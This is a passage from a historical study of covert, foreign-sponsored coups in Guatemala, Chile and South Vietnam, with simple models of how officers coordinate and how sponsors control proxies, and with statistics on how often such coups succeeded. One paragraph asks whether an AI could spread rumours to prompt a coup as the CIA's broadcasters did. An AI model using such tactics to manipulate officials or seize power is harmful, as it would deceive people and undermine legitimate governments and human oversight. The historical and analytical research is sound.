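A leak among diplomats had ended the 1952 plan, but headlines did not end this one, because priorities in Washington had changed. Acheson had cared more about protecting relations with Latin America than about removing Árbenz, and the Dulles brothers had the opposite priority. In April 1954 Frank Wisner, the CIA's head of covert operations, admitted that the operation "appears to be rather naked". Henry Holland, a new State Department official, was alarmed enough to get it suspended for a few days, but the Dulles brothers let it resume. During the invasion, Haney's staff still worried that Holland would stop them. They had less to fear from Árbenz, because he could prove the plot only to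 people who had no power over the plotters.

Exposure may even have helped the CIA with the Guatemalan army. American diplomats wanted to deny any involvement to the rest of the continent, but an officer in Guatemala City was more likely to abandon his president if he believed that the United States was behind the rebels. The United States kept up its formal denial long after the secret was out. The State Department's documentary history of the period, published in 1983, left out the CIA's role, and State Department (2003) corrected this in a separate volume.

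### A conference, a freighter and a radio station

In March 1954 the Organization of American States met in Caracas. Latin American governments wanted trade and credit, and Dulles wanted a resolution against communism that everyone would understand was aimed at Guatemala. The resolution passed by 17 votes to 1, according to The Foreign Service Journal. Guatemala's foreign minister, Guillermo Toriello, got louder applause than Dulles, but the vote left his country without allies.

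The United States had also blocked Guatemala's purchases of arms, and its army was running short. Árbenz secretly bought about 2,000 tons of captured German weapons from Czechoslovakia, and a Swedish freighter, the *Alfhem*, landed them on 15 May. He had planned to give some of them to workers' militias before the army found out, but army units closed off the pier as soon as the ship docked and took everything. The CIA's radio station was meanwhile spreading a rumour that the weapons were for unions and peasants, which was true. Three CIA-trained sabotage teams tried and failed to stop the trains carrying the weapons to the capital.

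The shipment gave Washington the evidence of Soviet involvement that it had tried and failed to fabricate. On 24 May the US Navy began stopping ships bound for Guatemala, including British and French ones. Cullather thinks the illegality of these stops was part of their effect, because a government that ignored the freedom of the seas was unlikely to respect a treaty against intervention.

The radio station, the Voice of Liberation, had gone on the air on 1 May. Its announcers claimed to be deep in the jungle, but they were recording in Miami, and later broadcast from a dairy farm outside Guatemala. They mixed popular songs and bawdy jokes with appeals to soldiers and threats to officials. David Atlee Phillips, the former actor who directed them, later wrote that there was unrest everywhere within a week. The CIA's office in the capital reported that the excitement soon wore off, and it complained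 until 22 May that the signal was too weak. Only one Guatemalan in fifty owned a radio. Luckily for the CIA, the government's own station went silent in mid-May for about three weeks to replace its antenna.

Castillo Armas's aircraft flew low over the capital on 26 May and dropped leaflets on the headquarters of the presidential guard. Barnes did not think it mattered much what the leaflets said. People could see that the rebels had aeroplanes, and one editorialist pointed out that the next load might be napalm.

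### The invasion and the ultimatum

The CIA divided its 480 men into four groups so that the attack would look broad and no single defeat could end it. El Salvador's police arrested one group of 60 before it reached the border. Castillo Armas crossed on the evening of 18 June, driving a battered station wagon, and took two days to capture Esquipulas, a town a few miles inside the country defended by a small police force.

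At Gualán, Lieutenant César Augusto Silva Girón and 30 soldiers fought 122 rebels for 36 hours without orders or reinforcements. Only about 30 of the rebels escaped death or capture. The next day the largest rebel group, numbering nearly 200, attacked the port of Puerto Barrios, where policemen and hastily armed dock workers defeated it. The survivors fled to Honduras and refused to come back. People in the capital panicked at first, but by 20 June the CIA's station was reporting that the government had recovered its nerve. An air raid on the city on 22 June hit one small oil tank, and the station called it "pathetic".

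Toriello had meanwhile gone to the United Nations. On 20 June the Security Council told all members to stop aiding the rebels, and Eisenhower was ready to use the first American veto to keep inspectors out of Guatemala. On 23 June he asked Allen Dulles what chance the rebels had without more aircraft. Dulles said "about zero", or perhaps 20 per cent with them, and Eisenhower sent two fighters.

Haney's hopes of a military revolt rested on one colonel. The censors blacked out his name in the passage about the CIA's visits to him, but he was almost certainly Elfego Monzón, who had talked of staging a mutiny. On 15 June the CIA's station chief went to his house without warning and asked him to overthrow Árbenz. The colonel was willing, but first he wanted the rebels to bomb the race track and drop tear gas on a pro-government crowd. Haney refused because a bombing raid would make the American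 role obvious, and the colonel kept waiting.

Árbenz and Díaz had let the rebels move inland, partly to avoid giving the Americans an excuse to land marines, and had sent most of the capital's best troops to defeat them at Zacapa, an army base near the Honduran border. A PGT official who visited the base on 23 June found the officers terrified and unwilling to fight. Árbenz then sent an officer he trusted, who returned on the 25th with the same report and an ultimatum that the Zacapa officers would march on the capital unless Árbenz resigned. They believed that the United States was threatening Guatemala because of him and his communist friends. The same day, Árbenz learned that the 150 men at Chiquimula had surrendered without a fight.

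Árbenz asked Díaz to arm the unions. Díaz agreed, then changed his mind and began plotting with Monzón and others. Only a handful of civilians turned up for weapons. The Voice of Liberation was announcing that rebel columns were closing in on the city. The broadcasts may have mattered most at this point, because union members who had once fought beside the army now expected to face both the army and the rebels.

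On the evening of 27 June, army officers forced Árbenz to resign in favour of Díaz, who promised to keep fighting Castillo Armas, the man in whose name the CIA had invaded. The American ambassador, John Peurifoy, wanted to bomb the capital. At six the next morning two CIA men visited Díaz, and one told him, "Colonel, you are not convenient for American foreign policy." Díaz stepped down. Five juntas held power in eleven days before Peurifoy forced the army to share power with Castillo Armas, who became president and held office until he was assassinated three years later.

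### Officers who want to be on the winning side

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains why an army might give in to a weaker force. He catalogued 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed by his count, and spent 300 hours interviewing participants. He tested whether the stronger side wins, as in a battle, or the more popular side wins, as in an election. According to a review in War on the Rocks, neither theory fitted the evidence. Most of the officers he interviewed said their politics had little to do with their choice. They picked the side that was more likely to win, to protect themselves and their soldiers.

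Singh calls a coup a coordination game, meaning that each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Officers in the middle of a coup have trouble telling who is ahead, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains, and a wrong guess can be very dangerous. The plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. It also reports his finding that coups by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. A general's claim to speak for the army is presumably easier to believe than a sergeant's.

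An officer's belief about whether a coup will succeed can decide whether he joins it. Suppose he gains B if he joins a coup that wins, loses C if he joins one that fails, and gains or loses nothing if he stays out. If he thinks the coup has a probability p of succeeding, joining is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, which is more than zero when p is greater than C/(B + C). An officer usually loses more from a failed coup than he gains from a successful one, so let B = 1 and C = 3, which makes the threshold 0.75. At p = 0.5, joining is worth 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so he stays out. A rumour then raises his estimate to 0.8 without adding any soldiers to the rebel side. Joining is now worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so he joins.

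The rumour can also come true because officers believe it. Suppose all the officers face these payoffs and the coup's chance of success equals the share of officers who join. If each expects half of the others to join, nobody joins and the coup fails, but if each expects four-fifths to join, they all join and it succeeds.

Threatening that the winners will punish officers who stay out lowers the threshold to C/(B + C + L), where L is an officer's loss from the punishment. With L = 2, the threshold is 3/6, or 0.5, so the officer who would not move at 0.5 is now on the point of joining. The CIA tried to raise L by warning of a terrible fate for collaborators.

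How people hear the news also matters. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh borrows from Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge, which is what everybody knows and knows that everybody else knows. An officer who gets a telephone call doesn't learn from it what his colleagues have heard, but one who hears a broadcast or sees an aeroplane over the capital can tell that others have heard or seen it too. The CIA's visits to a single colonel had the same weakness as the telephone call, and he kept asking for a spectacle that other officers could see. Bennett similarly argues that a sponsor has the most effect by changing expectations once an attempt has begun.

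The behaviour of Castillo Armas's recruits fits Singh's account very well. Where his men met no resistance, volunteers joined them, and his forces around Esquipulas and Chiquimula grew to 1,200. Near Zacapa, where the army was close, the rebel force shrank from 180 men to 30 in six days.

### What a rumour could not do

Rumours about the rebels' strength did not work on a commander who could see them. Silva Girón was cut off from his superiors at Gualán, which should have made him easy to bluff, but he faced 122 rebels and could judge their strength for himself. The dock workers at Puerto Barrios did not need to assess the overall balance of forces either.

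Bluffing is also hard against a leader who is visibly in control. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, models an army whose officers will rebel only if others do. Once a government has survived a coup attempt, everyone knows it is fairly strong, and officers may stay loyal however unhappy they become, because they don't expect others to rebel. Árbenz had helped defeat a military revolt in 1949, and his government had survived Salamá. This would explain why Haney's year of work produced no mutiny. Haney's threats may have worked against him, since they left officers afraid of one another and unwilling to speak.

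The officers at Zacapa fit the coordination account less well. Their garrison was crowded, with more troops arriving by the hour, and they had every opportunity to learn that the rebels were weak. If they had only wanted to be on the winning side, the news from Gualán and Puerto Barrios should have encouraged them. Cullather reports that they feared the marines would come if they defeated Castillo Armas. UMBC's *Topic Background* also reports that rumours of American troops turned many officials and soldiers against Árbenz.

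An officer who feared the United States did not need to guess what his colleagues would do. He might still have been weighing probabilities, but mainly the probability that Washington would get its way in the end, and the blockade, the arms embargo and the remarks of American advisers were good evidence that it would. He could not check whether Eisenhower really meant to send marines, but the threat rested on real power, which limits what the case can support about an AI. Experiments on AI persuasion may show that an AI could spread a rumour as well as Phillips's announcers did, but an AI without armed forces would have nothing to make the rumour credible unless officers thought it was acting for a state that had them.

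Some accounts give the propaganda more weight. Doyle and Kornbluh credit the CIA's psychological warfare with making assassination unnecessary. Richard Bissell, another senior CIA official, believed that Árbenz lost his nerve under the broadcasts and air attacks. Cullather rejects this, and the dates support him, though less decisively than he suggests. He writes that the ultimatum came before the all-out air offensive, but by his own account it reached Árbenz on 25 June, two days after Haney had ordered pilots to start attacking military targets. It does seem clear that the officers at Zacapa had already lost heart by the 23rd, but earlier propaganda and flights over the capital could still have frightened them. The CIA had spent months making the American threat vivid, so the effect of the threat can't be separated from the effect of the propaganda.

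When Eisenhower asked how many people had died in PBSUCCESS, the CIA's operation in Guatemala, its officials told him that only one rebel had. The agency's own records showed at least four dozen dead, according to Doyle and Kornbluh. The CIA took the operation as a model and used many of the same people against Cuba. Che Guevara, who had been in Guatemala in 1954, also drew a lesson from the coup. When he and Fidel Castro took power in 1959, they disbanded Cuba's old army and built a loyal one. When a small force of exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, there was no officer corps left for it to frighten into a coup, as EBSCO explains.

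## Paying and controlling local allies: Chile, 1970 to 1973

The CIA knew almost nobody in Guatemala's army and had to frighten officers it could not recruit. In Chile it had paid politicians and journalists for years, and in October 1970 it also found generals who were ready to act, but it could not control what they did or when they did it.

The best evidence comes from a Senate committee under Frank Church, which investigated the CIA in 1975. Its staff study, *Covert Action in Chile, 1963-1973* (Church Committee, 1975), covers CIA funding and contacts with Chilean officers, and a separate U.S. Senate report covers plots that ended in the deaths of foreign leaders. Chile is unusually well documented partly because the Ford administration wanted to limit the damage from disclosure to one country. According to the National Security Archive (2025), the committee's similar studies of Congo,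 Indonesia, Laos and a country whose name is still censored stayed secret. The CIA (2000) later gave Congress its own account.

### The two tracks of 1970

Salvador Allende came first in the presidential election of 4 September 1970 with 36.3 per cent of the vote, 39,000 votes ahead of Jorge Alessandri, a conservative. Because nobody had a majority, Chile's Congress had to choose between the two on 24 October. In the past it had always chosen the front runner. The CIA had spent up to $1 million on propaganda against Allende without backing either of his opponents. It had done far more in 1964, when it paid for over half the campaign of Eduardo Frei, the Christian Democrat who beat Allende that year. Nobody told Frei about the money. By 1970 he was the outgoing president, and the law did not let him stand again.

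Washington had seven weeks to keep Allende out of office, and it pursued two tracks. Track I consisted of the measures approved by the 40 Committee, a small group of senior officials who reviewed covert operations. The officials hoped that Congress would elect Alessandri, who would resign at once so that Frei could run against Allende in a new election. The committee set aside $250,000 for this plan. The only proposed use was bribing congressmen. Officials soon saw that this would not work, and the CIA never spent the money.

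The scheme needed Frei's consent, so the CIA tried to reach him through people he respected. It got Christian Democrats and churchmen in Europe and Latin America to visit or contact him, and it mailed foreign newspaper articles to him and his wife. In a partial count, the agency credited its propaganda with 726 articles, broadcasts and editorials in six weeks. The United States also moved to cut off credit and urged companies to stop investing, and a financial panic followed. Frei refused to interfere with the constitution.

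Track II began on 15 September, when President Nixon ordered Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, to prevent Allende from taking power. Helms noted that he could have $10 million, or more if necessary, and that the chance of success was perhaps one in ten. Nixon told him not to tell the State and Defense Departments or the American ambassador, Edward Korry, and nobody told the 40 Committee either.

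Even on Track I, Korry had permission to encourage a coup if Frei agreed to it, and to warn Chilean officers that American military aid would stop if Allende took office. On Track II the CIA sought a coup without Frei's agreement, and only a few people in the White House and the agency knew about it.

Intelligence analysts in Washington thought a coup impossible because the army was too committed to the constitution. The CIA's station in Santiago had only two agents in the armed forces, and neither could have started a coup. The station therefore borrowed the embassy's army attaché, Colonel Paul Wimert, and brought in four officers under false identities. Between 5 and 20 October the CIA made 21 contacts with senior soldiers and policemen. It promised strong American support, before and after a coup, to those willing to stage one.

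### The killing of General Schneider

The army's commander, General René Schneider, insisted that the army must accept whatever Congress decided. All the plotters wanted him out of the way, and the CIA agreed that no coup could succeed unless he was removed. On 13 October, CIA headquarters asked the station whether it could do anything to help remove him. The plan was to kidnap him. According to declassified cables published by the National Security Archive (2020), a private research group, the plotters then meant to fly him secretly to Argentina, blame Allende's supporters for his disappearance, arrest them, and set up a military junta.

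The CIA worked with three groups and soon dropped one as too extreme. Roberto Viaux, a retired general with a following among junior officers but no troops, led the more eager of the other two. He asked for weapons and life insurance, and the CIA promised him $250,000 to keep his movement going. General Camilo Valenzuela, who was still on active service, led the other group, which the CIA thought could carry out a successful coup.

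On 15 October Thomas Karamessines, who ran the CIA's covert operations, told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that Viaux had at most one chance in twenty of succeeding. They agreed that a failed coup would do harm. Headquarters then told the station to discourage Viaux from acting alone and encourage him to join other plotters. On 17 and 18 October a CIA officer told Viaux's representative that the agency would not supply him and that a coup would be premature. The representative answered that the coup would take place on 21 or 22 October, starting with Schneider's kidnapping. The station doubted this because Viaux had a record of false starts.

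CIA-backed officers tried and failed to kidnap Schneider on 19 October and again the next day. The CIA had agreed to give Valenzuela $50,000 for the kidnappers. In the early hours of 22 October it also delivered three submachine guns with ammunition to his group. Later that morning a different team, made up of Viaux's associates, stopped Schneider's car on his way to work. One of them smashed a window with a sledgehammer, Schneider reached for his pistol, and they shot him. He died three days later.

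The CIA's guns probably did not kill Schneider. A Chilean military court found that he was killed with handguns. There was also a machine gun at the scene, and the Senate investigators could not establish where it came from. Wimert recovered the guns and money he had given Valenzuela, and the guns ended up in the sea.

The CIA maintains that Viaux's group was acting independently by then, because the agency had withdrawn its support four days earlier. It had refused him supplies but had also told him to work with the other plotters. According to the National Security Archive, he did so, and planned the 19 October attempt with Valenzuela. The military court found that the two generals had been in contact throughout, and sentenced Viaux to twenty years in prison and Valenzuela to three years of exile. Viaux may have ignored a warning to wait, but he was attempting the same kidnapping that the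 CIA was paying Valenzuela to carry out.

Officials in Washington also gave conflicting accounts of who had been in control. Kissinger told the Senate committee that he had called off the coup plotting on 15 October and that nobody had told him about a kidnapping. CIA officials testified that the White House had known and approved. The committee could not decide who was right. The declassified minutes support Kissinger only on Viaux. On 16 October, CIA headquarters cabled Santiago that it was "firm and continuing policy that Allende be overthrown by a coup".

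After the shooting, the CIA officers in charge of Track II congratulated the station. They reasoned that the killers would now have to go through with a coup, because Allende would prosecute them if he took office. The agency's analysts soon reported that the shooting had united the armed forces behind Allende, and they were right. Congress confirmed him by 153 votes to 35. In November a member of Viaux's group who had avoided capture asked the CIA for money, and it paid $35,000. The CIA said it paid to keep the earlier contact secret, to keep the group's goodwill, and for humanitarian reasons.

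### When a proxy obeys

A simple condition helps explain why Viaux went ahead. Let q be the chance that the sponsor notices disobedience in time to respond, w the value to the proxy of the sponsor's future support, and g his gain from disobeying. If the sponsor cuts off a disobedient proxy, the proxy obeys when

q × w ≥ g

Suppose that q = 0.2, w = 10 and g = 3. By disobeying, the proxy loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average and gains 3, so he disobeys. The sponsor could watch him closely enough to raise q to 0.3, offer him support worth 15, or look for another proxy with less to gain.

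For Viaux, g was large and w was small. He wanted to keep Allende out of office, and Congress was about to vote. The CIA told him he would have its support later, but that might be too late. The condition also assumes that the sponsor objects to what the proxy does, and Viaux had little reason to expect punishment for kidnapping a man the CIA also wanted kidnapped. Lack of information was not the whole problem, because Viaux's representative had told the CIA what was going to happen and roughly when.

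The threat of losing support is weaker still if the sponsor fears what the proxy might reveal. Suppose the proxy expects to keep half of his support after he is caught. He then risks only 5 instead of 10, so even if the chance of detection rises to 0.5, disobeying costs him 2.5 on average and gains him 3. The CIA's $35,000 payment shows how this can happen. An open sponsor can dismiss an ally and explain why in public, but the CIA paid the associates of the men who had wrecked its plan.

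The condition gives a sponsor no hold over an unwitting proxy, who cannot fear losing support he does not know he has. Frei owed a large part of his 1964 victory to the CIA. As president he opened diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union, and in 1970 he turned down the scheme that Track I depended on. He might have refused even if he had known about the CIA's help, but the CIA could not use that help to put pressure on him without revealing it.

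### Where the money went

After Allende took office on 3 November 1970, the CIA resumed paying his civilian opponents. Estimates of the total vary with the period and the projects included. The Church Committee gives $8 million in one place and about $7 million in another. The 40 Committee authorised $8.8 million between March 1970 and October 1973, of which the CIA spent $6.5 million. The CIA could exchange dollars on the black market at up to five times the official rate, so the money bought more in Chile than it would have at the official rate.

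The Church Committee's figures for the main recipients are as follows.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposition parties, mainly the Christian Democrats | Nearly $4 million authorised, 1971–73 | Election campaigns, newspapers and radio stations |
| *El Mercurio*, the largest newspaper | $1.5 million spent | Keeping the paper in business |
| Business organisations | $124,000 authorised, September and October 1972 | Emergency support and election work |
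| Patria y Libertad, a far-right group | About $45,500 paid, 1970–71 | Creating tension in 1970, later demonstrations and propaganda |

The CIA also provided more than three-quarters of the 1973 budget of a research organisation whose staff drafted many of the opposition's bills in Congress. The agency spent much less on soldiers. Direct efforts to promote a coup cost less than $200,000 in the decade from 1963.

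It is hard to know how much difference the money made. A CIA memorandum credited *El Mercurio* and other subsidised media with an important part in setting the stage for the 1973 coup. But its purpose was to get the project renewed, so its author had reason to claim success. American intelligence analysts wrote in 1972 that the opposition was holding up well, but they did not know that the CIA was paying for much of it. The Church Committee's staff point out that nobody therefore estimated whether the opposition would have survived without American money.

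The CIA also had trouble controlling where its money went. Truck owners went on strike in October 1972 and again from July 1973 until the coup, and their unions could not have paid for such long strikes themselves. The 40 Committee never approved money for strikers, but in November 1972 the CIA learned that a private group it supported had passed them $2,800, against the agency's rules. The CIA rebuked the group but paid it again the next month.

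Patria y Libertad became harder to control as it grew more violent. Its members scattered steel spikes on the roads during the 1972 strike, and in July 1973 it claimed responsibility for the failed coup of 29 June. The CIA had stopped paying the group in 1971, though money may have reached it afterwards through the parties.

### What Washington knew and encouraged in 1973

By September 1971 the CIA had rebuilt its network in the armed forces and was getting almost daily reports of new plots. By January 1972 it was in touch, through an intermediary, with the leader of the group it thought most likely to succeed. It received reports on the planning of the 1973 coup throughout July, August and September of that year, and learned the exact date shortly beforehand.

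The CIA claims that by October 1972 American officials agreed that the Chilean military would eventually act and did not need help. This claim may owe something to hindsight, because the last joint intelligence estimate before the coup gave only an outside chance that the military would force Allende out.

Nixon wanted Allende gone. The California-Mexico Center's *The Coup in Chile* quotes Helms's notes of a meeting on 6 November 1970, where Nixon told his advisers that if there was any way to unseat Allende, they had "better do it". Documents reproduced in Nodal's *Si hay una forma de derrocar a Allende, hazlo* show that he wanted to look cool and correct in public while sending Allende a "real message". American economic aid fell from $35 million in 1969 to $1.5 million in 1971. Short-term credit from American banks fell from around $300 million in the Frei years to around $30 million in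 1972, for both economic and political reasons. By late 1972, about 30 per cent of the privately owned buses in Chile's cities were out of service for lack of spare parts or tires.

Meanwhile, military aid continued and sales of military equipment rose. In December 1971 the CIA gave a Chilean officer a packet that included a forged letter, to persuade the army that Allende's police were working with Cuban intelligence against its commanders. The CIA's station also drew up lists of people to arrest and buildings to capture in a coup, although the CIA says it never gave them to the Chileans. When the station suggested in November 1971 that its real objective was a coup, headquarters replied that it had no approval for one, but admitted that merely staying in touch with plotters might make them think they had American support.

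The evidence for direct American help with the coup itself is much weaker. In late August 1973 the CIA station wanted to give the opposition as much support as possible in bringing the military into Allende's cabinet. The new ambassador, Nathaniel Davis, objected that this could commit the United States to a coup, and headquarters ruled out any support for starting one. On 10 September, the day before the coup began, a Chilean officer told a CIA officer about the plan and asked for help. The CIA officer said the United States would not help because this was an internal Chilean matter, but that he would pass the request to Washington.

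The request counts against both sides of the argument, because an officer who already had an American promise would hardly have needed to ask the day before. But he must also have thought that the Americans might say yes. The Church Committee doubted that the United States was directly involved, but thought it had probably given the impression that it would not mind a coup. The CIA conceded in 2000 that it had probably appeared to condone one. The two accounts agree partly because both rely heavily on CIA files. They support the view that the Chilean officers made the decision and knew that Washington was unlikely to punish them for it.

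The officers did not need the CIA before the coup, so it had little influence over them afterwards. The Americans had planned to keep the opposition alive until the 1976 election, hoping it would beat Allende then. Instead, the junta suspended the Christian Democrats and the National Party, which the CIA had funded, and postponed elections indefinitely. The junta's four commanders had agreed to take turns as president, but Augusto Pinochet, the army's commander, soon filled their advisory committee with officers loyal to him. The committee recommended dropping the rotation, and Pinochet became supreme leader in December 1974. Many CIA officers had misgivings about his pursuit of power. CIA collaborators had helped write the junta's first economic plan.

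### Saigon, Washington and Guatemala City

In Saigon in 1963, the CIA had a man in the plotters' headquarters but still could not control what they did. That August, the State Department told the new ambassador, Henry Cabot Lodge, that he could promise the South Vietnamese generals support if President Diem would not get rid of his brother and adviser, Ngo Dinh Nhu. Kennedy reserved the right to change his mind until the generals gave the signal to begin. Lodge warned that a successful coup would need its own momentum and that Kennedy might not be able to control it.

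In early October General Duong Van Minh told Lucien Conein, the CIA's contact with the generals, that one option was to assassinate two of Diem's brothers, including Nhu. The station advised against firmly opposing the idea. John McCone, then the CIA's director, made it withdraw that advice, although he thought the United States was not responsible for stopping every such plot it heard about. Conein testified that he later told another of the generals, Tran Van Don, that Washington opposed assassination. Don answered, "Alright, you don't like it, we won't talk about it anymore," which left Washington knowing less about the generals' plans.

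Don had promised to show Lodge the plans four hours before the coup, but when it began on 1 November the embassy got four minutes' warning. Conein brought roughly $42,000 for food and death benefits to the generals' headquarters and spent most of the coup there. The next morning the generals asked him for an aircraft to take Diem out of the country. The embassy told him it would take 24 hours, and Diem and Nhu were dead before then.

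The Americans were almost certain to find out about the killings, but very unlikely to find out in time. The generals could also expect American support to continue, because Washington needed an ally against the communists. The U.S. Senate committee thought that the generals killed Diem spontaneously, out of anger that he had refused to resign or give himself up. If so, they may not have weighed the consequences at all, and a bigger threat to cut off aid might not have saved him.

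In Chile the United States could not control the regime itself. On 21 September 1976 a car bomb in Washington killed Orlando Letelier, who had been Allende's ambassador there, and his American assistant, Ronni Moffitt. FBI records described by the National Security Archive link the bombing to DINA, the Chilean secret police. They include summaries of prison letters by Michael Townley, a DINA agent. In documents that the United States gave Chile in 2016, the CIA attributed the order to Pinochet personally, according to the Archive's *CIA Cover-Up on Chile*.

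The CIA had not chosen Pinochet or put him in power, so he was not a proxy in the sense that Zahedi or Castillo Armas was. But he bought American arms and needed American goodwill, and he had seen how little his regime's crimes had hurt him. By April 1975 the CIA knew that DINA's chief, Manuel Contreras, was the main obstacle to a better human rights policy. A deputy director of the CIA still met him in Washington that August. Officials rejected a proposal to put Contreras on the CIA's payroll, but a mix-up led the agency to pay him once anyway. In June 1976 Kissinger told Pinochet that the US government sympathised with his regime. The bomb went off in Washington three months later. Pinochet probably knew that the Americans would investigate a murder in their own capital, but he had little reason to think that they would abandon him over it.

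Castillo Armas, who owed his presidency to the American ambassador, depended on Washington much more than Pinochet did. Washington hoped he would show Latin America an attractive alternative to communism. Instead, according to Cullather, he cancelled the land reform, banned political parties and took the vote away from illiterates, who made up most of the electorate. He also gave the secret police to the man who had run it under the old dictatorship. When Dulles pressed him to arrest Árbenz supporters who had taken refuge in foreign embassies, he let most of them leave the country.

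The United States could not credibly threaten to drop him, because his fall would have embarrassed the people who had installed him and might have brought the left back. It sent more aid instead. A member of his palace guard shot him in July 1957.

### Screening, monitoring and staged payment

Scholars who study proxy wars as a principal-agent problem usually recommend that sponsors screen their proxies, monitor them and pay them in stages. Screening is meant to find people who want the same thing as the sponsor, so that g is small. Monitoring raises q, and staged payment keeps w high because most of the reward is still to come. All three are harder for a sponsor that wants to stay hidden.

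To compare proxies, a sponsor has to approach more people than it will use, and those it rejects still know about the approach. After Schneider's death, CIA headquarters worried about exposure, and the station sent a list of risks that included the CIA officers with false identities, the meetings with Chilean soldiers, Korry's telephone calls and the guns. Most of these risks came from the hurried search for suitable Chilean officers. The CIA's assessment of Viaux was accurate, but he went ahead with his plot after the agency rejected him.

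Monitoring puts the sponsor's people close to the plot. Conein's presence at the generals' headquarters made American involvement hard to deny, and he refused to look at the bodies of Diem and Nhu because he feared it might damage American interests. In Chile, the CIA's monitoring may have encouraged the plotters, who were sensitive to any sign of American approval. Secrecy at home also weakens monitoring, because people can't check an operation they don't know about. Korry and the 40 Committee would have been the obvious people to question Track II, but Nixon had kept it from them.

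Paying a proxy in stages creates more transactions that someone may trace or talk about, and if the payments stop, the sponsor is left with a disappointed man who knows its secret. The sponsor also finds it hard to stay in control. In the Dominican Republic in 1961, the CIA gave three carbines to people plotting to kill the dictator Rafael Trujillo, then sent four submachine guns to the American consulate for them. Part of the written justification was to keep the group confident that the agency would honour its earlier promises, so those promises had created an obligation to send more weapons.

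Kennedy's advisers then changed their minds. They did not want anyone to overthrow Trujillo until they knew who would replace him, and they never let the consulate hand over the submachine guns. On 29 May Kennedy approved a cable saying that the United States must not risk any association with a political assassination. The plotters killed Trujillo the next evening, mostly with handguns and shotguns.

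## How often sponsored coups worked and how they were exposed

Iran, Guatemala and Chile are standard examples partly because the coups succeeded, so they are a poor guide to how often sponsored coups work. They are an even worse guide to how often the sponsor stays hidden, because historians cannot write about a sponsor nobody has discovered.

### Counting the American operations

O'Rourke tried to list every American attempt to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989, including the failures. She combined press reports and congressional inquiries with declassified documents from the National Archives, several presidential libraries and the National Security Archive. She found six overt operations and 64 covert ones, 45 more than in the largest earlier academic study.

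O'Rourke counts an operation as a success if the people Washington backed came to power. By that test, 25 of the 64 covert operations (39 per cent) succeeded. Four of the six overt operations succeeded, but with so few cases, one fewer success among the six would have cut the rate from two-thirds to a half.

Each entry is a whole operation, which could last for years and use several methods. O'Rourke lists Chile from 1962 to 1973 as a single success, although it includes the failure to keep Allende out in 1970 and a coup in which the American role is disputed. Some of the successes did not involve coups. In Italy from 1947 to 1968, for example, the CIA intervened in one election after another against the communists, as the journalist Stephen Kinzer notes in a review of the book. O'Rourke also lists plots in Syria, which ended in 1957, and in Grenada in 1979, but marks them as aborted, and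 the total of 64 appears to exclude them.

Operations failed most often against the hardest targets. O'Rourke classes an operation as offensive if it aimed to overthrow a military rival or break up its alliance, which in practice meant the Soviet Union and its allies. Only three of these 23 operations succeeded. The others tried to stop a country from drifting towards the Soviet side or to keep it under American dominance, and 22 of 41 succeeded, excluding two aborted plots. Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable 13-3*, a set of reviews of the book by political scientists, point out that the first eighteen offensive operations all relied on supporting dissident groups and all failed. Fifteen of the eighteen began in 1949 and 1950.

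O'Rourke argues that Washington kept trying because secrecy moderately lowers the chance of success but greatly reduces the sacrifice involved, so officials thought they might as well make the attempt. Jenna Jordan, one of the reviewers, asks why anyone would make even a small sacrifice for something that will probably fail. Another reviewer, Jon Lindsay, thinks a covert attempt may also encourage resistance, because the target's leaders can infer that the sponsor does not care enough to use its army, while they themselves are fighting for survival.

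O'Rourke blames the failures on vague orders that protect deniability, poor supervision of proxies, the sponsor's habit of abandoning them, and the target's counterintelligence. *The Coordination Tradeoff* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, finds that among 66 covert operations, those involving a moderate number of American agencies did best. Adding a few agencies brought in expertise, but adding too many made coordination difficult.

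### Why lists of coups give a higher rate

The Cline Center lists 472 coups since 1945 in which the plotters took power and 408 attempts that failed. That success rate of 54 per cent is well above O'Rourke's 39 per cent, but the difference does not show that foreign help makes a coup less likely to work.

O'Rourke's 39 per cent success rate covers many operations that were never meant to produce a coup. If the eighteen early failures in which the United States backed dissidents against communist governments are left out, 25 of the remaining 46 operations succeeded. That is 54 per cent, the same as the rate for coups in general, though the match is partly luck because the 46 still include elections and rebellions. O'Rourke also counts American operations that came to nothing as failures. If the Cline Center's 281 conspiracies are counted the same way, the rate for coups in general falls to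 41 per cent, close to O'Rourke's original figure. Neither rate is a good measure of how much a sponsor improves a coup's chances.

The two lists also count different things. In Iran the plotters failed on 15 August 1953 and succeeded on 19 August. A list of single coups could reasonably count a failure and a success, but O'Rourke counts one successful operation. Her Guatemalan success runs from 1952 to 1954, so it includes the plan that Acheson cancelled. A sponsor that tries several times against the same government should succeed more often per operation than per attempt, which makes 39 per cent look worse, if anything.

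The choice of targets has the opposite effect. Officers who plot on their own can wait until the government is weak, and most presumably give up if they don't expect to win. A sponsor chooses a government whose foreign policy it dislikes, whether or not the local army is ready to rebel. O'Rourke found that the United States did best against weak states that were democratic and already its allies. The Diplomat's *As US-China Competition Grows, Will Covert Regime Change Make a Return?* (2020) quotes her remark that the easy successes "tended to be the ones that were least needed".

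Target governments may also have become harder to overthrow. Kinzer argues that Mosaddeq and Árbenz did not understand what the CIA could do and governed fairly open societies that were easy to penetrate. Later leaders, he argues, watched their own security more closely and allowed fewer independent centres of power. O'Rourke's figures partly support this. Outside the Soviet bloc, four of the six operations that began and ended before 1958 succeeded, compared with three of the eleven that began in the last decade of the Cold War. These are small numbers, and Washington may have chosen worse targets later.

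A fair test would compare foreign-backed coups with similar coups that had no foreign backing. The Cline Center's notes on foreign involvement could be a starting point, but they do not measure how much the foreigners helped, and the comparison would count coups with undiscovered sponsors as unsponsored.

### Whether sponsors got friendlier governments

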